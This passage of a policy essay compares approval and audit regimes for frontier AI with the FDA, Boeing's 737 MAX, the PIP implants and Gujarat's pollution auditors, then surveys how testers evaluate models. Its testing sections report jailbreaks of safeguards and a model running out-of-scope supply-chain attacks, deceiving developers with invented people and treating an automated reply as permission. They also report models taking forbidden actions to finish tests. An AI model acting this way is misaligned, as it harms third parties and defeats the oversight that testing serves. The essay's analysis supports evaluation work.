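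A stricter review might stop 9 of the dangerous products but delay 27 of the safe ones. The table shows the net benefit of each review if a delay counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Harm from one dangerous product | Ordinary review: stops 8, delays 9 | Strict review: stops 9, delays 27 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −1 | −18 | No review |
| 5 units | +31 | +18 | Ordinary review |
| 50 units | +391 | +423 | Strict review |

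The strict review stops one more dangerous product but causes 18 more delays, so it is better only if a dangerous product does more than 18 times as much harm as a delay. People can therefore agree on how accurate a review is and still disagree about whether to have it.

The example leaves out the time that safe products spend waiting to pass. Suppose the ordinary review of each of the other 81 safe products does a tenth as much harm as a wrongful delay. The total harm from delay rises from 9 units to 17.1, and a dangerous product must now do at least 2.1 times as much harm as a wrongful delay to justify the ordinary review. Counting Peltzman's missing drugs would raise the total further, because a company that expects a long and expensive review may never develop the product.

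The result also depends on how common dangerous products are and how well the review detects them. If only 1 product in 100 is dangerous, the ordinary review stops an average of 0.8 dangerous products and delays 9.9 safe ones for every 100 it examines, so the harm from a dangerous product must be more than 12 times the cost of a delay to justify the review. If the review can't detect the danger at all, it only causes delay, and no amount of possible harm can justify it unless the wait produces new evidence.

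Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat applied this kind of reasoning to real diseases in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will appear to work. The researchers calculated the percentage that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs, including their side effects, and from rejecting effective ones.

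They put the best figure at about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and at 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. The usual standard was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer. These figures depend on how they valued death, disability and side effects, which patients may value differently. But the result is a strong argument against judging every product by one fixed standard, and against general claims that the FDA is too slow or too fast.

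### Could AI models need approval like medicines?

In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models, a rule that could burden his smaller competitors. Academic researchers have also taken the idea seriously. One careful assessment is *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist known for his history of the FDA.

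Carpenter and Ezell study *approval regulation*, in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government decides whether to allow sales based at least partly on the results. They conclude, for four reasons, that simply copying this system would work poorly for frontier AI.

An AI model is hard to define as a product for approval because it can change afterwards. A pill has the same ingredients five years after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, give it access to new tools or let it compute for longer on each question, and any of these changes can give it new abilities. Reviewers would never finish if every change needed a new approval, but if no change did, the original approval would soon be out of date.

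The possible harms are also harder to estimate. A drug trial measures an agreed result, such as how many patients survive for a year, and compares patients who take the drug with others who don't. For some AI risks, nobody can list the ways a model might do harm or give each a probability. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, and it makes the calculation of false approvals and false delays much less reliable, because *H* might be small or larger than any harm an earlier product has done.

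AI risks can spread, and withdrawing a model may not stop them because stolen copies can remain in use. By contrast, a dangerous drug mainly harms the people who take it, and a recall can stop most of the damage. AI can also cause harm before anyone applies for approval. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so a rule that only controlled the model's release would not have prevented the attack.

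Several companies may share responsibility for what an AI model does. One trains it, another adapts it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth supplies the computers. A drug, by contrast, usually has one manufacturer, which can run the trials and answer for the results.

These objections are strongest against a single approval just before release. *Certified Safe* proposes two government approvals to address some of them, one before large-scale training and another before deployment, followed by monitoring. The first would let officials check a developer's security before a dangerous model exists. But officials still wouldn't know what the model will be able to do, because even developers can't fully predict that. *Certified Safe* also lists running reliable experiments on models as one of the main difficulties.

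If an authority regulated developers instead of models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, it would not have to decide when an updated model becomes a new product. But a well-run company can still make a dangerous model, just as a well-run drug company can make a harmful drug, so regulating developers does less to solve the problem of testing.

Delay is also likely to do more harm in AI than in most other industries. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI took about seven weeks to replace a model it had shelved. A ten-month review might not approve a model until its developer no longer wanted to sell it. The 30-day window in the US government's voluntary framework for AI reviews suits the industry better, if testers can learn enough in that time. A long delay would also keep useful models from people who need them, including security staff who could use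 a new model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

The case for approval is therefore strongest for models that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. For these models, even a small chance of stopping a disaster could outweigh many delays, if the tests can detect the danger. For an ordinary chatbot update, the burden of the same review would probably outweigh its benefit. It is hard to sort models into these two groups before testing them, because a smaller or cheaper model can sometimes be more capable than a larger one.

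Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from less demanding kinds of regulation while researchers improve the tests, and they leave open requiring approval for AI later. Drug regulation developed in a similar way, with 24 years between the 1938 law and the requirement for explicit approval. A rule like the 1938 one would make a developer submit its safety evidence and then let it release the model unless officials objected within a fixed period. This would limit the delay for safe models, but it would let a dangerous one through if the agency had too few experts to read the evidence in time.

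## Who should do the inspecting: officials, the maker's staff or paid auditors?

An agency with too few experts can use experts from the company it regulates or let private auditors do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies heavily on manufacturers' staff, while European governments leave much of the checking of medical devices to private firms. Both systems have failed badly at least once. An experiment in India tested how to get honest work from paid auditors, and its results matter for the audits that AI companies have promised.

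### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees acted for the FAA. They examined designs and test results and could declare that part of the aircraft met federal rules. Boeing paid their salaries, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The FAA had once appointed such representatives one by one, but a 2005 rule let a manufacturer choose and manage them.

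The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

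In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation. Key FAA officials did not learn how much more powerful the software had become. Boeing also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed.

In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and the company's engineers knew that such a delay could be catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but congressional investigators later found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

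On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then estimated that the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in the same way and killed 157 people, which brought the total to 346.

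In September 2020, the final report by the House Transportation Committee's majority staff, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. The report also cited a 2016 survey that Boeing had kept to itself. In that survey, 39 percent of the FAA representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

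Delegation was only part of what went wrong. An official who reads a company's documents can also miss what the company leaves out, and in 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury later acquitted the one pilot who stood trial.) Delegation was supposed to help with this problem, because the FAA's representatives inside the company could see what an outsider couldn't. They saw some warning signs, but they worked for managers who wanted the aircraft approved on schedule.

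### Taking authority back, and returning some of it

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with a representative's work. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems such as MCAS. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still punish representatives through decisions about pay and layoffs.

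In November 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX and gave that job to its own staff. But on 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, still blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though nobody died. Investigators found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without refitting four bolts. An FAA inspector at the end of the production line could hardly have seen that bolts were missing behind the cabin wall. The National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed Boeing's training and supervision, but it also criticised the FAA's audits and enforcement for failing to correct repeated problems with the company's records.

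In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general delegation for three years. From 29 September it also let Boeing issue final certificates for the 737 MAX and the 787 again in alternate weeks, with FAA staff issuing them in the others. Boeing therefore began 2026 signing for roughly half of these aircraft. The FAA said the change would free its inspectors to watch the aircraft being built, and the missing bolts give that reason more weight.

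The wider case for delegation is also strong. Makers' staff and other private representatives have done more than 90 percent of the FAA's certification work for years. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, the agency's acting head, told the Senate that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The agency would have had to hire many of them from the manufacturers. Under delegation, American airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a passenger crash that killed large numbers of people. The collision over Washington that ended this period did not result from a fault in the airliner's design. In early 2020 an aviation expert committee advising the Transportation Secretary concluded that the FAA should keep delegation and improve it.

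Boeing had lobbied for wider delegation, so its praise for the system is weak evidence, but the shortage of experts is real. The shortage is even more severe in AI, so an authority might let some of the developers' own staff review models on its behalf, much as compliance staff do under enforced self-regulation. The 737 MAX case suggests that the authority would have to choose these people itself, hear from them directly and protect their pay. It would also need enough experts of its own to understand their warnings.

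### The implants that a private certifier approved

A private certifier doesn't report to the maker's managers, but it may still want to keep the maker as a customer. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in dozens of countries. European law did not require government approval before sale, but it did require PIP to hire a *notified body*, a private organisation that a European government has authorised to certify medical devices. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German firm, which examined the implants' design documents and PIP's quality controls.

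For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap silicone gel that no authority had approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP staff hid the unapproved gel before each visit. TÜV Rheinland did not test finished implants or check PIP's purchase records, which might have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women had PIP implants. A British review found that these ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence of a long-term health risk.

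TÜV Rheinland said it was a victim of the fraud and had done what the law required. The EU's Court of Justice partly supported this in 2017, ruling that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, though it had to act if it saw signs of a problem. So a certifier could follow the rules and still miss a fraud of this size. European rules now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, but device makers still choose and pay their certifiers.

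Officials did only slightly better. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory and sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. That inspection concerned saline implants, so it does not show that an inspector would have found the silicone gel. The French authorities let the implants stay on sale for about nine years before they looked closely.

### Paying pollution auditors differently in Gujarat

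The Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence on two things the PIP case can't show: how often paid auditors get things wrong, and whether changing who pays them would help. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the audit system for some factories and left it alone for others.

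Since 1996, a court had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and send a report to both the factory and the regulator. The system had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

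Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Duflo and colleagues write that regulators, auditors and factories all agreed before the study began that the reports were unreliable.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

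1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, about $900, which covered the cost of the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 for each audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

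To find out how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories that still used it, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Across all the pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

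The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution where they had been assigned at random and paid from the central fund, so the change came from the incentives and not from better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, a network the researchers belong to. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator rarely closed factories slightly over a limit but did act against bad offenders. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the factories at least once as a penalty.

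Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software chooses the auditor, so neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another, and a simple example shows why. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $8 million from a developer over the next four years, and a damaging report has a 50 percent chance of ending the relationship. Honesty costs the auditor $4 million on average. If re-checks expose one false report in five, the penalty for lying must exceed $20 million to deter it. If an authority chooses the auditor instead, and the developer can't influence future assignments, a damaging report no longer puts the auditor's fees at risk. The auditor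 might still save $500,000 by skipping the tests, but a penalty of just over $2.5 million would deter that. Without re-checks, an auditor with an assured fee could do no work and still be paid.

Some dishonesty continued under the new system. Of the auditors' particle readings, 39 percent still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings at the same factories. Auditors also still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters on the day of the visit. The researchers warned that their results might not apply to other industries. Re-checking is easier for smoke than for AI, because two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instrument. AI also has few frontier developers and few qualified auditors, which leaves less room for random assignment. An authority could still choose the auditor itself and have a second team repeat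 part of the work.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

Two articles from the auditing industry complain that the White House Accord doesn't specify who may serve as a company's outside auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications, does not explain what independence requires and has no rules for conflicts of interest. A company would keep its promise even if it hired a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agreed on a scope that left out the main risks, as would a company that paid for a thorough investigation.

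Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) calls for rules on auditors too. According to its summary, a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Gujarat's cheap audits suggest that undercutting is a real danger. But both articles come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which provides the kind of AI assurance her article recommends, and stricter qualifications would keep out some of its competitors.

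Desai asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on quality. All but the quality checks resemble the safeguards that Gujarat already had on paper. Desai's requirements would leave each developer free to choose its auditor, which is the first thing the experiment changed.

### California's two audit laws

California has gone further than the Accord in defining an acceptable auditor. On 9 September 2026 the governor signed two laws that give that job to the state's Government Operations Agency.

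SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, which it calls *independent verification organisations*. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending or removing them. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider whether an organisation has enough technical experts and is free from the control of the company it assesses. The company may pay the organisation at market rates, but the payment must not depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

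The law does not require developers to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. A developer that gets an audit can use it in court as relevant evidence, but it does not settle the case. The legislature also removed some of the bill's stronger parts. A January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and a California Assembly analysis describes audits against an "advanced safety standard". The final law includes neither the commission nor that standard. It relies on the agency to find suitable standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

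AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join a public register before they sell or carry out audits of the controls that an AI company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from checking their own work. It also bars people from auditing a company if, in the previous year, they had an important role there in the matter under audit. Auditors must state in their reports what they didn't examine and what evidence was missing. Employees of an auditing firm can report misconduct to the state, and the agency can remove a firm from the register.

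An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a frontier developer could therefore write it a favorable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

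The table compares these arrangements with the ones in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work | Who must receive the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory, at a negotiated price | The regulator in theory, rarely in practice | The factory and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineers who repeat 20 percent of readings | The factory and the regulator |
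| California's laws | The developer | The developer; under SB 813 the fee can't depend on the result | The agency, which may investigate complaints | The developer |
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody specified | The developer's board committee |

SB 813 sensibly bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer can easily get around the ban by paying the full fee for a critical report and hiring a different auditor the next year. AB 1405 is also weak because it requires the auditor to give its report to the developer and not to the state. In Gujarat, the factories cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to read the results. An audit that only the developer sees will put little pressure on a dishonest company, though it can still help an honest one find its mistakes.

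Both laws may be a first step toward compulsory audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that they build the infrastructure for later audit requirements, and Illinois has already passed an audit requirement. If California makes audits compulsory, its lawmakers could also have the agency assign the auditors, which would be easier to do before auditors and developers form long relationships.

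### Should governments certify the auditors?

Dean Ball, a former White House staff member, wants a similar national system. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he proposes that a federal agency or council license private auditors, as governments license accountants, and leave the review of developers to them. The auditors would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework and how it controls the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Separate bodies might cover cyber risks, biological risks and a developer's internal governance.

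Ball prefers private bodies to an agency for three reasons. They could pay far more than the government and buy computing power quickly. They could invent new kinds of audit, such as continuous checks that use AI. Foreign governments might accept their results more readily than an American agency's. His account of CAISI, the government's own testing body, supports the first point. CAISI hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, but senior officials fired him within days. The rest of its staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of a crisis over powerful new models.

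The government could require the largest developers to get a certificate, or reward those that do with protection from some lawsuits or access to federal contracts. Ball expects big customers and insurers to avoid a developer without one in any case. That would make the certificate worth having, but it would also give the developer more reason to pressure the auditor. An auditor that depends on three or four clients may find it very hard to fail one. Ball's essay does not say who would choose each developer's auditor or pay for the work. Judging by Gujarat, that is the most important part of the design. Having only one auditor for each type of risk would at least stop developers from shopping around.

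Ball also responds to the objection that the auditors would only be checking a company against rules it wrote itself. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are in the best position to write a good one, and that the auditors would learn enough inside the companies to help write a common standard later. Letting developers write their own rules is a reasonable place to start, as long as someone can reject rules that are too weak. Under enforced self-regulation, the agency has that power. If no authority has it, a developer can pass its audit more easily by promising less.

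He discloses that he was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay and that he has ties to Fathom, the organisation that California's Senate analysts list as the source of SB 813. He also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have expressed support for the general idea. Developers may prefer private auditors because the auditors have more expertise than officials, or because a company can replace an auditor but not an agency.

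### Evaluators inside the company, and levels of assurance

An auditor who visits for two weeks sees mostly what the company has prepared. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company and could see problems as they arise. They might hear about a failed test the same day, or notice that a team had changed a model after the official evaluation. PIP could hide its gel because it knew when the auditors were coming, but it is harder to hide things from someone who is there every week.

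But being on site is not enough. Boeing's FAA representatives were in the building every day, and federal inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant saw boric acid on the reactor without understanding what it meant. People who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions. Boeing's case suggests that whom evaluators answer to matters most. At present, companies set the terms on which evaluators work. If a developer can end evaluators' access, approve what they publish or hire them afterwards, the evaluators have reason to be careful about what they report. An evaluator whom an authority appoints for a fixed period, and who can report to it directly, would be in a much stronger position.

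Readers of an audit also need to know how deeply the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four *AI assurance levels* to show this. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely on the company for much of their information. Higher levels require more time and more access to the company's records, staff and internal systems. At the highest level, checking is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. That might make it strong enough to support a treaty between rival countries, but nobody yet has the technical tools to do it. The paper treats the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

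These levels would fix one of the problems Desai describes, since a company could no longer present a quick review as a thorough investigation. They would also make clear that most early audits will assume the company is telling the truth. PIP and the 737 MAX both passed reviews that made this assumption. But a higher level does not make the auditor independent, and a developer could still choose a lenient firm for an ambitious audit. Brundage's organisation exists to promote AI auditing, so it has an interest in the idea being adopted.

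### Dividing the work between officials and auditors

A government can divide the job among these groups. The 2024 paper *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine inspection and auditing systems, mostly American, including those for aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. It found that public bodies tended to do more of the work where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were poorly understood, and where checking was difficult or exposed sensitive information. Private auditors did more where there were many similar products to check and the tests were routine. No agency could test every radio device on the market, for example, and a faulty one rarely does much harm.

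The paper turns this pattern into three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is. It then asks who has the skills and staff to do it, or could build them up at a reasonable cost. Only after that does it choose the auditor. For frontier AI, this leads to the following division:

- Officials, or specialists whom they appoint, should run the tests that concern the gravest risks or national security, and those that need access to a model's inner workings or expose sensitive information.
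- Private auditors under public supervision can check a company's management and most of its security, because these audits resemble ones that already exist in other industries.
- Private auditors can also run standard tests that only require putting questions to a model and scoring the answers.

There are so few frontier developers that officials could realistically do the hardest tests themselves. But Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, and that a single threat might occupy up to a dozen of them. At the Food and Drug Administration, technical specialists make up more than 70 percent of auditing teams. Stein and colleagues call their staffing figures rough and base them on the size of the AI industry in 2024, but the industry has grown enormously since.

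A more basic weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that the comparison shows how governments have divided the work but not whether their choices made anyone safer. The paper lists aviation as an industry where public bodies are highly involved, yet Boeing's employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. An agency can have full legal responsibility for a review and still get nearly all its information from the company.

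The order in which a government builds its inspection system may matter as much as how it divides the work. In several of the industries that Stein and colleagues studied, including aviation and medical products, officials first learned to do the checks themselves, then wrote standard procedures and handed more of the work to private auditors. An agency that starts this way can recognise a bad audit. If governments leave AI audits to private firms from the beginning, their own staff may never learn enough to supervise them, and it would be hard to take the work back after a failure.

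## Can inspectors find what matters in an AI model?

A steamboat inspector could pump water into a boiler and see whether the boiler held, but nobody has an equally simple test for whether an AI model could attack a company or help someone build a weapon. Government testers have found important abilities and faults in AI models, but they are much better at showing that a danger exists than at ruling one out.

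### What testers do

An AI inspection can have up to five parts. The simplest is a set of hundreds of questions that testers put to the model, scoring its answers. This costs little and is easy to repeat, but a model that can explain an attack may not be able to carry one out, so testers also set long tasks. In a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network, the model works by itself for hours while testers record how far it gets.

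Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add *classifiers*, separate programs that block harmful activity. Testers often run these tasks with those safeguards switched off to see what the model could do for someone who had stolen it or found a way around them.

Inspectors also test a model's safeguards. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025, said that UK AISI had found a way around the protections of every system it tested. But the protections had improved a lot. Finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, took its expert testers several hours, compared with minutes for the previous generation of the model.

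In the fourth part, inspectors examine the model's internal workings, meaning its weights and the calculations it performs as it answers. In the fifth, they read the developer's records and question its staff, much as they would at a nuclear plant or a drug factory.

### What each level of access can reveal

The developer usually decides which of these parts an outsider can carry out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of how much this matters and distinguished four main kinds of access.

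| Access | What the inspector gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends the model inputs and reads its outputs | Dangerous answers and actions that the tests happen to trigger | Failures that no test triggers, and the reasons for the ones it finds |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | More precise measurements and better ways to search for faults | Most of the model's inner workings |
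| White-box | Sees all the weights and internal activity, and can retrain the model | Abilities that safety training has hidden, and signs of what the model knows | How the developer built the model and responded to warnings |
| Outside-the-box | Sees code, training data, internal test results and other records | Shortcuts, harmful training data and warnings that the developer ignored | How the model behaves, unless the inspector also tests it |

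Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so they can prove that a fault exists by triggering it but can't prove that it is absent. White-box access helps because testers can briefly retrain the model on a few harmful examples, which sometimes undoes almost all of its safety training. If a dangerous ability returns, the developer had only suppressed it, not removed it.

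Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only compare how the model answers self-described conservatives and liberals. A white-box tester can check whether the model's internal activity differs between the two groups. If it doesn't, the model has no information to base the flattery on. Finding no difference is stronger evidence than a set of good answers, but the methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

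*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box testing as the minimum for any audit because it shows how the actual system behaves, which documents can't do. This is compatible with the case for deeper access, since an inspector who can see inside a model can also run black-box tests.

Time and information also matter. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposed three levels that combine them with access to the model. The lowest level gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level gives grey-box access and substantial information, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one. The highest gives white-box access and comprehensive information, and might suit a model whose release depends on the test results.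 The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define what that means in practice.

Most outsiders have far less than the highest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* found that access to models' internals, source code, training data and internal test results was still highly limited at the start of 2026. Government testers have had more access. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily let UK AISI and CAISI examine their safeguards in 2025, with what the British government called deep access to their systems.

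### What UK AISI has found

UK AISI's best-known test is a cyber range called The Last Ones. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

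The range was easier than many real networks. Nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that in May a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because with so few attempts two equally capable versions could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

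UK AISI built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. The range has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. The results, published on 1 December 2026, were much more one-sided. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

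The newest model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. A network setup error also gave the models more initial access than UK AISI had intended. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

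These ranges measure what a model can do when testers tell it to attack. In September, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets that its instructions didn't cover. In a simulation with the classifiers switched off, the model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model invented people to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

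GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the simulation. The model still occasionally attacked targets outside that scope, so unclear instructions can't explain all the attacks.

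A developer that only asked its model whether such attacks were acceptable might have learned little of this. Cheating on tests is also common. UK AISI found that every model it tested sometimes took forbidden or out-of-scope actions to complete a cybersecurity task, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 12.6 percent of tests. Testers also need to read the record of what the model did, because they could mistake cheating for skill if they look only at the final score.

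### What CAISI has published

CAISI's most detailed public results concern Chinese models. It could test many of these models without permission because their developers had published the weights. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

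A later test checked a developer's claims against an official evaluation. DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. On a private software test, for example, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had chosen its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them to suit the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own setup for errors.

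Private questions make it harder for a developer to train its model on the answers, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check CAISI's work. Outside checks matter because the US government has an interest in the result. When CAISI announced the 2025 findings, the commerce secretary said that "American AI dominates". DeepSeek also had an interest in choosing tests that favoured its model. Giving the private questions to another government's testers would be one way to check both CAISI and DeepSeek. CAISI and UK AISI have already jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

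### When a model recognises the test

Any test can mislead if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this for years. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the cars ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected these conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. During normal driving it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

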